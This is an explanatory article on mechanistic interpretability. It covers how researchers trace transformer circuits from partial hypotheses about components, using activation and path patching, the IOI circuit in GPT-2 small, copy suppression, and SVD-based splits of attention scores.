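# Tracing neural network circuits from partial hypotheses about their components

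## What circuits are and what makes a hypothesis partial

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how trained neural networks compute their answers. Training sets a network's weights automatically, and nobody specifies what the individual parts are for, so researchers have to work that out afterwards. They often look for a circuit, which is a set of the network's parts and the connections between them that together produce one behaviour.

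Researchers seldom find a whole circuit at once. More often, they notice one component whose function they think they can guess, then work backwards to the components that feed into it. The guess is usually incomplete and sometimes partly wrong. How useful it is depends on how the network's components pass information to each other and on what kind of error the guess contains.

### The residual stream

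Most of this work concerns transformers, the architecture behind today's large language models. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a vector, a long list of numbers, for each token position. The vector starts as an embedding of the token itself, and every layer then adds to it. Two kinds of component do the adding: attention heads, which carry information from one position to another, and MLP layers (multilayer perceptrons), which process each position separately. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, treat this running total, the residual stream, as a communication channel. It does no processing of its own. Each component reads from it through a linear projection and adds its result back in. Just before layer $L$, the stream at one position is therefore

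$$x^{(L)} = e + \sum_{l<L}\Big(\sum_{h} a_{l,h} + m_l\Big)$$

where $e$ is the embedding, $a_{l,h}$ the output of head $h$ in layer $l$, and $m_l$ the output of that layer's MLP.

Backward tracing relies on this sum. Suppose a component responds to how far the stream points along some direction $w$. The dot product $w \cdot x^{(L)}$ splits into one term per upstream (earlier) component, and each term is that component's contribution. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, used this split on Othello-GPT, a small transformer trained to predict legal moves in the board game Othello. Once they had a direction meaning "this square is empty", they could project each first-layer head's output onto it to see which heads supplied the information.

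The shares in this split are exact only if the scale is held fixed, because the network rescales the stream before each component reads it (layer normalisation). The split also goes back only one step, so it identifies the components that wrote along $w$ but doesn't explain why they did. Going further requires another direction, and therefore another hypothesis about what those components read.

### Three inputs to every attention head

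An attention head reads the stream in three ways. At position $i$ it computes a query, $q_i = W_Q x_i$. At every position $j$ up to and including $i$ it computes a key, $k_j = W_K x_j$, and a value, $v_j = W_V x_j$. Leaving out a scaling constant, it then computes

$$A_{ij} = \mathrm{softmax}_j(q_i \cdot k_j), \qquad \mathrm{output}_i = W_O \sum_j A_{ij} v_j$$

The softmax turns the match between the query and each key into weights that sum to one. Queries and keys therefore determine where the head attends, while values determine what information it reads from there. An upstream component can change the head's behaviour through any of the three, so Elhage and colleagues distinguish Q-, K- and V-composition.

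The best-known example is the induction head, which continues repeated text. After "A B … A", it attends to the earlier B and raises the score of B as the next token. In the simplest version, a previous-token head in an earlier layer writes "the token before this one was A" into the residual stream at B's position. The induction head uses this information to compute its key at B, which then matches the query from the second A. Someone who traced only the value input would find the token B but miss the previous-token head, which the match requires.

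The three inputs also triple the number of possible connections to check. GPT-2 small, the OpenAI model researchers have used for much of their circuit analysis, has 12 layers of 12 heads. A head in the last layer has 144 upstream components (the embedding, 132 heads and 11 MLPs), and each can affect it through the query, the keys or the values. That makes 432 possible connections into a single head, without distinguishing between token positions.

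### Circuits, ablation and patching

Researchers represent the network as a graph. The nodes are components, typically attention heads and MLP layers, though a finer graph may use single neurons or learned features. An edge runs from one component to a later one that takes its output as input. A circuit is a subgraph responsible for some behaviour. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) gives the standard example, a circuit in GPT-2 small for indirect object identification (IOI). In this task, the model completes "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". The circuit has 26 attention heads, including the Name Mover Heads, which attend to "Mary" and copy it to the output.

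It is safer to say "a circuit" for a behaviour than "the circuit". In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) extracted 75 circuits for a simple copying task from five Pythia models, varying how common the input tokens were. The circuits differed in structure, but edges found with one group of tokens mostly worked for the others. The authors found no reliable evidence that the computations differed.

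Researchers can test whether a component belongs in a circuit by **ablation**, which removes the information in the component's output. Zero ablation replaces the output with zeros, which is crude because downstream components may rely on the output's usual average. Mean ablation replaces the output with its average over a reference set of inputs, which removes only the information that varies across the set. Wang and colleagues averaged over sentences with three unrelated names, which kept the grammar but removed the clue given by the repeated name.

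**Activation patching** is more selective. It replaces a component's activation with the one the same component had on another input. The researcher runs the model on a clean prompt and on a corrupted prompt that differs in some chosen respect, then runs one of them again with a single activation taken from the other and lets the rest of the computation proceed. (Path patching, a variant, restricts the change to chosen connections.) The choice of corrupted prompt determines what the experiment can find. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) gives the example of "The Colosseum is in", which a model should complete with "Rome". Patching from "The Louvre is in" picks out components that process the landmark, while patching from an Italian translation picks out those that process the language. The experiment does not detect components that are unaffected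 by the change. So even a researcher who assumes nothing about any component must first choose which difference between inputs to study.

The direction of the swap matters too. Putting clean activations into the corrupted run, or *denoising*, tests whether a component is sufficient to restore the behaviour. Putting corrupted activations into the clean run, or *noising*, tests whether the component is necessary to maintain it. Heimersheim and Nanda show how far these can diverge with two components, A and B, that feed a third, C:

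| How C depends on A and B | Denoising one component at a time finds | Noising one component at a time finds |
|---|---|---|
| C needs both A and B | C only | A, B and C |
| C needs either A or B | A, B and C | C only |

Showing that a component is sufficient for a behaviour also may not show where its information came from. A late component's clean activation already contains the results of the upstream components that fed it, so restoring that activation alone can restore the behaviour.

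Single-component patching has a further weakness, because a component's effect can depend on the state of the others. Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026) showed in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* that the standard measurement mixes these interactions in with the component's own effect. In the IOI circuit, this hid some components and inflated the measured effects of others. *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?* (2026) gives exact results for idealised pairs of sites, where the mathematical form of the connection between the sites determines which interactions patching one site cannot detect.

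**Faithfulness** measures how much of the behaviour the whole circuit preserves when everything outside it is ablated. For IOI, it is usually measured by the logit difference. A logit is the raw score a model gives a candidate next token, and the difference between two logits is the natural logarithm of the ratio of the two probabilities. Over many IOI sentences, GPT-2 small's logit for the right name exceeds its logit for the wrong one by 3.56 on average, a gap at which "Mary" is about 35 times as probable as "John". When Wang and colleagues ablated everything outside the circuit, the average gap fell by 0.46 to about 3.10, at which "Mary" is about 22 times as probable. The circuit therefore retains 87% of the model's performance (3.10 / 3.56 ≈ 0.87).

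A circuit can score high and still be missing components. Wang and colleagues tested a smaller circuit without several groups of heads, and it came within 0.1 of the full model, closer than their complete circuit. The score also depends on which connections the evaluation keeps. Some evaluations keep every outgoing connection of each selected component, even those the discovery method rejected. Bayat Makou and colleagues found that this raised a circuit's apparent accuracy by as much as 85 percentage points over keeping only the selected connections.

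### What a component does and whether it matters

Ablation and patching show that a component matters to some behaviour, but not what the component does. Khan, Kohli and colleagues (2026), in *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?*, call finding the components that matter localisation and working out what they do explanation, and observe that automation has advanced localisation much more. Localisation might show, for example, that head 9.9 contributes to the logit difference. The hypothesis that head 9.9 attends to a name and copies it describes the head's function, and so implies things the first claim does not, for instance that the head should copy other names too.

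A hypothesis can be right about what a component does but wrong about how much it matters, or the reverse. When Wang and colleagues knocked out all the Name Mover Heads at once, the logit difference fell by only 5%, because other heads took over the copying. The account of what the Name Movers do was sound, even though that number alone would suggest they were unimportant. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) accordingly treats any description of a component's role as a hypothesis that still needs validation.

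### Four ways to be partly right

A partial hypothesis describes a component's function correctly in some respects but is wrong or incomplete in others. When Khan and colleagues scored descriptions written by AI agents, they graded a description "partially correct" if it captured a component's main role but included false claims about the mechanism. For tracing, it helps to specify more precisely what is wrong with the hypothesis.

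A hypothesis can be partial because it covers only some inputs. Wang and colleagues noticed that head 10.7 (layer 10, head 7) lowers the correct name's score, and called it a Negative Name Mover Head. In *Copy Suppression*, McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023) then examined the same head on general web text. They found that when earlier components predict a token that has already appeared in the context, the head attends to that earlier appearance and lowers the token's score. This account, which includes names as a special case, explained 76.9% of the head's effect.

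A hypothesis can be partial because it is too coarse. GPT-2 small has two heads in layer 5 that are both labeled induction heads but behave differently. Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024), in *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders*, found that head 5.1 mostly responds when at least two tokens in a row repeat, whereas one is enough for head 5.5. When they changed longer repeats so that only one token still matched, head 5.1's average attention to the token after its earlier occurrence fell from 0.55 to 0.05, while head 5.5's still averaged 0.43.

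A hypothesis about a component can be partial because it omits a second function. In GPT-2 small, attention head 10.2 copies digits seen earlier in a text and also helps to complete the random-looking strings at the end of web addresses. Kissane and colleagues ablated each head in layer 10 on synthetic examples of both tasks, and ablating head 10.2 had the largest effect on each. They estimate that about 90% of the model's heads have at least two functions. This estimate is rough because it relies on people inspecting the ten learned features most associated with each head, but it suggests that most hypotheses that give a head only one function are probably incomplete.

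*It names the wrong variable.* Earlier researchers were right that Othello-GPT keeps track of the board, but they looked for a record of which squares were black and which were white. A linear probe, a simple classifier trained on the residual stream, recovered those colours with only about 75% accuracy. Nanda and colleagues instead trained a probe to predict whether each square belonged to the player about to move or to the opponent, and its accuracy exceeded 99% in the later layers.

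These faults overlap, because a label that omits a head's second function also fails on some inputs. But head 10.7 seems to do mostly one thing, which the first label described too narrowly, whereas head 10.2 does two unrelated things, so describing one correctly does not help predict the other.

A trace can also reach relevant components when the hypothesis behind it is faulty. Wang and colleagues concluded that part of the IOI circuit passes along a "position signal" marking where the repeated name first occurred, and they traced it to particular upstream heads without working out exactly what it encoded. Kissane and colleagues later found that these heads do carry the signal, but that it had been misdescribed and depends on whether the name came before or after the word "and". When they replaced the relevant attention outputs with ones from very different sentences that preserved this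 relation, 93% of the logit difference survived. When they changed only "and" to "alongside", 43% survived.

A researcher can use a guess about one component to narrow down which of a head's three inputs to follow, at which token position, and along which direction in the residual stream. Some errors in the guess will exclude components that the researcher needs to find. Unguided search avoids that risk by scoring components or connections on their effect on the output, without assuming what any of them does, but it has to examine far more candidates and returns a circuit whose parts have no descriptions. Whether a rough account of one component is a better starting point for finding the rest of the circuit than no account therefore depends on which errors the tracing procedure can tolerate.

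## Tracing back from the output with provisional labels

A network's output is the one place where a researcher knows from the start what the numbers mean, so a trace can begin there without any hypothesis about a component. Wang and colleagues traced back from the output to work out how GPT-2 small performs the IOI task. They found the attention heads that directly change the output scores, guessed what those heads do, and used the guess to choose which of the heads' inputs to follow next. They repeated this for the heads that supply those inputs, back to the earliest layers. Each guess became a label, such as "Name Mover Head". Several labels were partly wrong, so the circuit also shows how accurate a label has to be for tracing to work.

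### Path patching

In ordinary activation patching, replacing the output of a head in layer 8 affects every later component that reads it, so a change in the answer does not show which connection mattered. Wang and colleagues introduced path patching to measure the connection between a chosen sender and receiver.

Take the sentence "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", and suppose the question is whether head 8.6 influences the query that head 9.9 computes at the final "to". The procedure needs a contrasting sentence with the same grammar but three unrelated names, such as "When Anna and Peter went to the store, Tom gave a drink to". No name repeats there, so nothing marks one of them as the answer. The measurement then takes four runs of the model:

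1. Run the original sentence and save every head's output.
2. Run the contrasting sentence and save the output of head 8.6.
3. Run the original sentence again, giving head 8.6 its output from the contrasting sentence and holding all other heads at their saved outputs. Recompute the MLPs and layer normalisation, and record the query that head 9.9 would now compute.
4. Run the original sentence a last time, insert the recorded query into head 9.9, and let everything downstream run normally.

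The more the logit difference between "Mary" and "John" falls in the last run, the more the answer depends on that connection. Holding the other heads fixed in step 3 blocks every route through a third head, leaving only the direct route and routes through MLPs. Wang and colleagues averaged the result over more than 200 pairs of sentences and repeated the procedure for each possible sender.

### The IOI circuit, from the answer to the earliest heads

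The trace took four rounds of patching, which differed only in the receiver. In every round, the measured quantity was the logit difference and the contrasting sentences had three unrelated names.

| Receiver, and token position | Heads with a large effect | Where those heads attend | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output scores, at "to" | 9.6, 9.9, 10.0 | "Mary" | Name Mover |
| Name Movers' queries, at "to" | 7.3, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10 | the second "John" | S-Inhibition |
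| S-Inhibition Heads' values, at the second "John" | 0.1, 3.0 | the first "John" | Duplicate Token |
| S-Inhibition Heads' values, at the second "John" | 5.5, 6.9 | "went", just after the first "John" | Induction |
| Induction Heads' keys, at "went" | 2.2, 4.11 | the first "John" | Previous Token |

The first round needed no label because the task defines what counts as a useful effect on the output. Patching three heads sharply lowered the logit difference. On average, these heads gave 59% of their attention to the correct name, such as "Mary", and Wang and colleagues guessed that they copy whatever name they attend to. To check, they passed name tokens through each head's value and output matrices, as if the head attended to nothing else. The same name was among the five highest-scoring tokens more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head. Patching two other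 heads, 10.7 and 11.10, *raised* the logit difference. These heads lowered the logits of the names they attended to, and Wang and colleagues named them Negative Name Mover Heads.

The next round of tracing was the first that the Name Mover label affected. If these heads copy what they attend to, the next step is to explain why they attend to "Mary" rather than "John". Wang and colleagues set aside the values, since the heads seemed simply to copy them. They also set aside the keys, because "Mary" comes early in the sentence and the key there probably holds little information about the task. In this kind of transformer, each position receives information only from itself and earlier positions, so nothing at "Mary" can reflect the later repetition of "John". That left the query at "to". Patching into it identified four heads, and patching all four together made the Name Movers attend more to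 the first "John" and less to "Mary". Wang and colleagues therefore called the four heads S-Inhibition heads, where S stands for the subject, "John".

For the S-Inhibition Heads, Wang and colleagues relied less on the label and patched all three inputs. The values mattered most, and the queries had no significant direct effect. Patching the keys revealed three more heads with blurrier attention patterns, which they added to the circuit as "fuzzy" versions of the Duplicate Token and Induction Heads.

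The last round relied on knowledge from outside the task. Heads 5.5 and 6.9 attended from the second "John" to "went", the token after the first "John", as induction heads do. The known induction mechanism requires a previous-token head that feeds the induction head's keys, so Wang and colleagues patched into the keys at "went" and found two such heads. On random repeated text, these two had the highest previous-token scores of any heads in the model.

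One question about the middle of the circuit remained, namely what the S-Inhibition Heads tell the Name Movers. Wang and colleagues replaced these heads' outputs with outputs from altered sentences, which swapped the names' positions, changed the repeated name, or did both. Two signals accounted for most of the results:

$$\text{logit difference} \approx 2.31\,S_{\text{pos}} + 0.99\,S_{\text{tok}}$$

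Here $S_{\text{pos}}$ is 1 when the signal about the position of the first "John" is intact and −1 when it is reversed. $S_{\text{tok}}$ takes the same values for the signal about the repeated name's identity, and is 0 when the name is unrelated. With both signals reversed, the formula gives −3.30 and the measured value was −3.16, so the model favored "John" over "Mary" by about as much as it normally favors "Mary".

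The trace still missed the heads that take over the copying when the Name Movers are removed. Wang and colleagues found these eight Backup Name Mover Heads by removing all three Name Movers and repeating the first round. With them, the circuit has 26 heads: 3 Name Movers, 2 Negative and 8 Backup Name Movers, 4 S-Inhibition, 4 Induction, 3 Duplicate Token and 2 Previous Token Heads.

### How well the circuit passed its tests

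Because a circuit can lack components and still score well on faithfulness (87% here), Wang and colleagues added a test of completeness. Write $F$ for the average logit difference, $M$ for the whole model and $C$ for the circuit. For any set $K$ of heads in the circuit, the incompleteness score is

$$|F(C \setminus K) - F(M \setminus K)|$$

If the circuit is complete, removing $K$ should affect it as it affects the whole model, so the score should stay small for every $K$. The score was small for randomly chosen sets and for whole classes of heads. But when the researchers built $K$ one head at a time to make the score as large as possible, it reached 3.09, or 87% of the model's original logit difference of 3.56. (The faithfulness figure is the same percentage by coincidence.) The worst sets mixed heads from several classes, so it was hard to tell from them what the circuit was missing.

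The minimality test checks whether each head is needed. A head passed if removing it changed the circuit's performance after some set $K$ of other heads had already been removed. All 26 heads passed, though the smallest effects were only about 1% of the original logit difference. For example, removing head 9.0 lowered the score from 0.45 to 0.41 after most of the other name-copying heads had been removed.

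These tests covered heads, not the connections between them. As *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) points out, Wang and colleagues described their circuit as a set of edges but measured its faithfulness by ablating whole nodes. The circuit also leaves out the MLPs, which stayed active throughout the tests. Removing any single MLP after the first layer did little harm, but removing all of those later MLPs at once lowered the logit difference to −1.1.

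Wang and colleagues used the labels to predict a failure of the full model. If GPT-2 small finds the answer by detecting which name repeats, repeating "Mary" as well should cause errors. They inserted sentences such as "Mary had a good day" before the final clause, and the model rated the wrong name more likely 23% of the time, up from 0.7%. With an extra mention of John instead, the error rate was 0.4%. They conceded that someone could have found such examples without the circuit.

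### Which wrong labels the trace survives

A label can affect a trace only through the choices a researcher bases on it. In the IOI work, the researchers took the quantity they measured and the contrasting sentences from the task, before they had labeled any head. The labels influenced which heads they used as receivers, which of those heads' inputs they followed, and at which token. A wrong label will produce the same list of upstream heads as a correct one if it leads to the same choices.

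The original description of the position signal, which Kissane and colleagues later revised, was a harmless mistake of this kind. Patching into the S-Inhibition Heads' values at the second "John" identifies the same upstream heads whether the signal encodes the position of the first "John" or which side of "and" it is on, because the measurement does not depend on what the values encode.

A test built on the faulty description still found where the position signal originates. Wang and colleagues patched the Duplicate Token and Induction Heads with outputs from sentences that altered the signal. The logit difference fell by at least 88% as much as when they patched the S-Inhibition Heads. When they changed the repeated name but kept the positions, the fall was under 8% as large. The test worked despite the faulty description because swapping "Mary" and "John" changes both the position of "John"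 and which side of "and" it is on. For the same reason, the test could not show which description was right.

When the researchers lengthened the start of the sentence, so that every name moved to a later position, the S-Inhibition Heads' outputs had almost the same effect as before (a logit difference of 3.57 against 3.56). Someone who took "position" to mean absolute position, and used only this contrast to search for its source, would have found nothing upstream.

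Labels do more damage when they lead a researcher to exclude a real input. Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod and colleagues (2023), in *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching*, provide a measured example. They turned path patching from a way of searching for connections into a way of testing a whole set of them. Consider a network with two layers, $f_0$ and $f_1$, each of which adds its result to the residual stream:

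$$G(x) = f_1(f_0(x) + x) + f_0(x) + x$$

The input $x$ appears four times, once for each path from input to output. Giving each path its own copy produces

$$G_T(x_0, x_1, x_2, x_3) = f_1(f_0(x_3) + x_2) + f_0(x_1) + x_0$$

We can now directly test the claim that $f_1$ does not use $f_0$'s output by replacing $x_3$ with a different input and seeing whether the result changes. In general, to test a hypothesis about which paths matter, we give all other paths a different input. This method is a simple case of causal scrubbing, which can also test claims about what the components compute.

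Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues tested hypotheses about two heads labelled as induction heads in a small two-layer transformer, using ordinary web text. They scored each hypothesis on how closely the model's loss on each token matched the original, with 0% meaning no better than scrambling every path through the two heads and 100% meaning a perfect match. The standard hypothesis, in which the key comes only from a previous-token head and the query and value come straight from the token embeddings, scored 28.2%. Revising it to let the heads read token information that had passed through first-layer heads raised the score to 48.6%, and letting them match on the last few tokens instead of just one raised it to 55.2%.

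To find what was still missing, the researchers looked at which tokens the restricted model predicted worse than the original. Many were names that had already appeared in the text, such as "Newport", even when they weren't part of a longer repeated phrase. Head 1.5 seemed to have a second behavior, which the researchers called parroting: it raised the scores of earlier tokens in proportion to how likely such tokens are to recur. Parroting requires the key to carry the identity of the token at its own position, a path excluded under the induction label. Restoring that path raised the score to 73.5%. A researcher who trusted the label would have traced the key back only to the previous-token head and missed this path.

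How well such a score detects errors depends on how it is averaged. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues compared the two models token by token. Wang and colleagues measured faithfulness by comparing two averages, so sentences on which the circuit does too well can cancel out those on which it does too badly. Neither score guarantees that the set of paths is complete. If the answer is effectively a majority vote among several components, any majority of them can reproduce it, and a hypothesis that omits the rest will still pass.

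### From negative heads to copy suppression

Wang and colleagues speculated that the Negative Name Movers lower the model's confidence so that its mistakes incur a smaller loss. McDougall and colleagues re-described head 10.7 as a copy suppressor and calculated that this explains 76.9% of its effect. To get this figure, they kept only the behavior that their account predicts. They let the head pass on information only from the 5% of context tokens that the model was predicting most strongly at that point, and only to lower those tokens' own scores. They deleted the rest of the head's output or replaced it with an average. This disturbed the model's predictions 23.1% as much as removing the head's direct effect altogether.

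Copy suppression accounts for 82% of head 10.7's effect when measured by the model's average loss, but only 45% when measured by the size of the change in loss on each token. Keeping just the predicted attention, or just the predicted output, also preserved more than half the effect of many other late heads, so a score well above zero does not by itself distinguish head 10.7. However, head 10.7 scored higher than all the others on the combined test.

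The new label also changes where to look upstream. "Negative Name Mover" suggests a Name Mover with its sign reversed, whose query would therefore come from the S-Inhibition Heads. Copy suppression implies that the query depends on what the model is already predicting, which in the IOI task is largely determined by the Name Movers. McDougall and colleagues replaced the Name Movers' contribution to the two negative heads with one from a sentence with three unrelated names. The heads then attended almost equally to "Mary" and the first "John", with an attention gap of 0.08 for head 10.7 and 0.0006 for head 11.10.

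This dependence helps explain why removing the Name Movers did so little harm. Without them, the negative heads had less to suppress, so they stopped lowering the correct name's score. McDougall and colleagues attribute 39% of the model's recovery to this. The Backup Name Movers work differently, attending less to a name while the Name Movers are copying it and more once the Name Movers stop.

Their account is weakest on the query. When they recomputed head 10.7's attention using only the residual stream directions that represent predicted tokens, they recovered 25% of its effect. Including related words and fitting an adjustment for every token in the vocabulary raised this to 61%. In the IOI task, the part of the Name Movers' output outside the direction for "Mary" contributed slightly more to head 10.7's preference for that name than the part along it. Tracing only the direction implied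 by the label would therefore have underestimated the connection. Path patching captures both parts because it replaces a Name Mover's whole output.

### Multiple-choice answers in Chinchilla

Lieberum, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?*, tried the same approach on Chinchilla, a DeepMind model with 80 layers and 64 heads per layer. Chinchilla has 70 billion parameters, compared with 117 million in GPT-2 small. They studied how it answers multiple-choice questions from six topics of the MMLU benchmark, particularly how it produces the letter A, B, C or D after identifying the correct answer text.

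The researchers also started at the output. Of more than 5,000 heads and MLPs, 32 heads and 13 MLPs accounted for 80% of the total positive direct effect on the correct letter. When the researchers replaced only these 45 components' activations with those from a question with a different correct letter, the model gave that letter most of the time. They then sorted the heads by where they attended. The most interesting group, the Correct Letter heads, attended from the last token of the prompt to the letter of the correct answer.

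Each letter comes before its answer text, so the model cannot have read that text when it processes the letter. The information about which answer is right therefore probably reaches these heads through the query. Lieberum and colleagues patched into the queries, but unlike Wang and colleagues, they measured the heads' attention to the correct letter instead of the final answer. This measurement depended on the heads' provisional label. If attention to the letter had been incidental to the heads' function, the search would have found the causes of something irrelevant. The patching identified six heads. Three of them, the "content gatherers", attended to the end of the correct answer's text, and the most prominent, head 18 in layer 24, had already shown a large total effect on the output but only a small direct effect.

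The researchers also followed the values, which Wang and colleagues had skipped for the Name Movers, reasoning that those heads just copy. The Correct Letter heads copy too, but the information they copied came from a diffuse set of MLPs in the early and middle layers, so in this case the label "copying head" would have been a poor reason to ignore the values.

Lieberum and colleagues then tried to say what the queries and keys encode. For each head, three dimensions were enough to reproduce the attention pattern on ordinary questions without loss of performance. They guessed that these dimensions represent "the Nth item in a list", with the query specifying an item and each key giving its letter's place. To test this, they changed the prompts and checked whether the same three dimensions still worked:

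- Different separators between the answers, or no introductory sentence, made no significant difference.
- With random capital letters such as O, E, B and P in place of A to D, the three dimensions recovered only a third to a half of the loss (the negative log probability of the correct label).
- With the numbers 1 to 4, Chinchilla itself did the task badly, and the Correct Letter heads seemed to contribute nothing.

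The label was therefore accurate for standard questions but only partly accurate for lists in general. The queries and keys for random letters pointed in roughly the same directions as those for A to D but were smaller, which suggests a mixture of list position and something specific to the familiar letters. The discovery of the content gatherers still held, because that search had used only the heads' attention to the correct letter, not the meaning of their queries.

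### The docstring circuit

In another circuit from 2023, a label makes up for a gap in the patching. The circuit is part of a transformer with four layers of attention heads and no MLPs, and it predicts the next argument name in a Python function's documentation. If a function takes the arguments `state`, `size` and `shape` in that order, and its documentation has already described `state` and `size`, the model should predict `shape`. *Docstring official*, a page in the AutoCircuit software library's documentation, lists the heads that Stefan Heimersheim and Jett Janiak identified.

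Their trace depended on which inputs they contrasted. They replaced, in turn, the correct argument in the function's definition, the arguments before it, and the arguments already described in the documentation. Each replacement revealed the heads that carried that piece of information. Head 1.4 was acting as an induction head, but none of these replacements could reveal the previous-token head it should need, because that head reads the marker `param`, which was the same in every version of the prompt. Knowing how induction works, the researchers changed one of the markers and found a likely candidate, head 0.2.

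The researchers estimated that the circuit recovered up to half of the model's performance. Eight heads alone chose the right argument 42% of the time, compared with 17% for guessing. The full model managed 56%, or 72% once the researchers removed two heads that lowered its accuracy. Measured above chance, the circuit therefore achieved about 64% of the full model's accuracy and 45% of the improved model's. As *Docstring official* notes, this test patched whole heads and not the specific connections in the circuit, so it has the same limitation as Wang and colleagues' test of the IOI circuit.

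Head 1.4 already had two labels in this circuit, because it also attended to recent tokens in another part of the prompt. Follow-up work examined about five million rows of its attention pattern from web text and code, and also found that in code it often attended from one line's indentation to an earlier, deeper indentation. On prompts built around this behavior, the model's top prediction was always correct. When the researchers forced the head to attend to the start of the text instead, accuracy fell to 4%. The docstring trace could not have revealed this function because none of its prompts required it.

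### What later work changed

The manual method was slow, and Lieberum and colleagues urged others to automate it. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues, 2023) had automated the patching a few months earlier. Its algorithm also works back from the output, but it tests every incoming connection before anyone labels the components, so a wrong label cannot exclude an input. In the paper's main IOI example, all nine heads the algorithm found were in Wang and colleagues' circuit.

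That circuit has become a standard for judging other methods. *S^3martCirc* (2026) still scores automated searches by how many of the circuit's heads they recover. But the circuit describes an average over many sentences, and Bayat Makou and colleagues cite later traces of individual prompts showing that the IOI circuits fall into several families.

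## Tracing what made an attention head attend

The patching experiments on IOI averaged over hundreds of sentences, and their results depended on the contrasting sentences the researchers chose. Other methods explain a single event on a single prompt, such as head 9.9 putting most of its attention on "Mary" at the final "to". A researcher can observe this without knowing what the head is for, and then ask which upstream components caused it. The attention score is a sum over those components, so the researcher can look for the cause among the terms of that sum, without a contrasting sentence.

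### Splitting the attention score

Call the position that attends the destination, $d$, and the position it attends to the source, $s$. Before the softmax, the score is the dot product of a query and a key. Substituting their definitions gives

$$A'_{ds} = q_d \cdot k_s = x_d^\top\, \Omega\, x_s, \qquad \Omega = W_Q^\top W_K$$

This is a bilinear form, meaning that it is linear in each of $x_d$ and $x_s$ when the other is fixed. Since $x_d$ is a sum of what upstream components wrote, the score is also a sum, with one term per component.

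That sum is exact but not very informative, because almost every upstream head adds something to it. In *Sparse Attention Decomposition Applied to Circuit Tracing*, Franco and Crovella (2024) computed it for two of the Name Mover Heads in GPT-2 small. Many heads scored high, and the known connections from the S-Inhibition Heads did not stand out. They got a much clearer result by splitting $\Omega$ as well.

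The singular value decomposition (SVD) writes a matrix as a sum of simple pieces:

$$\Omega = \sum_{k=1}^{R} \sigma_k\, u_k v_k^\top$$

The vectors $u_k$ have length one and are perpendicular to each other, and so are the vectors $v_k$. The singular value $\sigma_k$ gives the strength of each piece. In GPT-2 small there are at most 64 pieces per head, although the residual stream has 768 dimensions. If $o_c$ is what component $c$ wrote at the destination, the score becomes

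$$A'_{ds} = \sum_c \sum_k (o_c \cdot u_k)\, \sigma_k\, (v_k \cdot x_s)$$

Each term is large when component $c$ writes along $u_k$ at the destination and the source token's vector points along $v_k$. The pair $(u_k, v_k)$ therefore works like a communication channel into the head. A signal is what one component writes into such a channel.

Other ways of splitting $\Omega$ would also give terms that add up to the score, so the choice of singular vectors needs a justification. Franco and Crovella argue that training could produce singular vectors that align with features. Among rank-one matrices of a given norm, the outer product of two vectors $x$ and $y$, scaled to that norm, gives them the highest score. Training a head to match two features could therefore give it a singular pair pointing along them. But singular vectors are perpendicular, so several features can each align with a different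 one only if the features are nearly perpendicular too. *Singular Vectors of Attention Heads Align with Features* (2026) gives conditions under which the alignment provably occurs, and confirms predictions that follow from it in GPT-2 and Pythia. The methods below all depend on this alignment to some degree.

### A head with two directions

Suppose a head has only two singular directions, of strengths $\sigma_1 = 2$ and $\sigma_2 = 1$, and divides its attention between only two tokens, "Mary" and "John". The vector for "Mary" measures 1 along $v_1$ and 2 along $v_2$, and the vector for "John" measures −1 and 2, so the names differ only along direction 1. Three upstream components write at the destination: A writes 1 along $u_1$, B writes 4 along $u_2$, and C writes 0.25 along $u_1$ and −0.5 along $u_2$.

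| Signal | Added to the score of "Mary" | Added to the score of "John" | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, direction 1 | 1 × 2 × 1 = 2 | −2 | 4 |
| B, direction 2 | 4 × 1 × 2 = 8 | 8 | 0 |
| C, direction 1 | 0.25 × 2 × 1 = 0.5 | −0.5 | 1 |
| C, direction 2 | −0.5 × 1 × 2 = −1 | −1 | 0 |
| Total | 9.5 | 4.5 | 5 |

Without the usual scaling constant, a score difference of 5 gives "Mary" 99% of the attention. B adds four times as much to the score of "Mary" as A does, but it adds just as much to the score of "John". The softmax depends only on differences between scores, so deleting B doesn't change the attention. Deleting A's signal lowers the attention on "Mary" to 73%, and deleting C's signal in direction 1 as well lowers it to 50%. C as a whole lowers the score of "Mary" by 0.5 and seems to oppose the attention, but splitting it by direction shows that one of its two signals supports it.

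### Reading connections from the weights

The matrices that define these channels are fixed once training ends, so a researcher can look for connections without running the model at all. Elhage and colleagues had proposed a composition score for this purpose:

$$CS(W_1, W_2) = \frac{\lVert W_1 W_2 \rVert_F}{\lVert W_1 \rVert_F\, \lVert W_2 \rVert_F}$$

Here $W_1$ describes what an earlier head writes, $W_2$ describes what a later head reads, and $\lVert\cdot\rVert_F$ is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. A high score means the earlier head writes into directions the later one reads. In *Talking Heads*, Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2024) tried the score on GPT-2 small and found it too noisy to use, because heads known to interact often scored no higher than random pairs.

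Applying the SVD to the earlier head's matrix removed much of the noise. One of the 64 pieces of S-Inhibition Head 8.6 had a composition score with Name Mover 9.9 five standard deviations above the average. The other S-Inhibition Heads also each had a single dominant piece. When Merullo and colleagues deleted one such piece from the weights, 9.9's preference for attending to the correct name usually fell by 7–14%, but deleting the piece from Head 7.3 alone had little effect.

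They also controlled what the channel carried by replacing the output of head 8.10 with a multiple of a single vector, the direction its dominant piece writes into. Multiples of one sign made head 9.9 avoid the first name in the sentence, and multiples of the other sign made it avoid the second, regardless of which name was the right answer. The signal therefore encoded the order of the names and did not depend on the names themselves.

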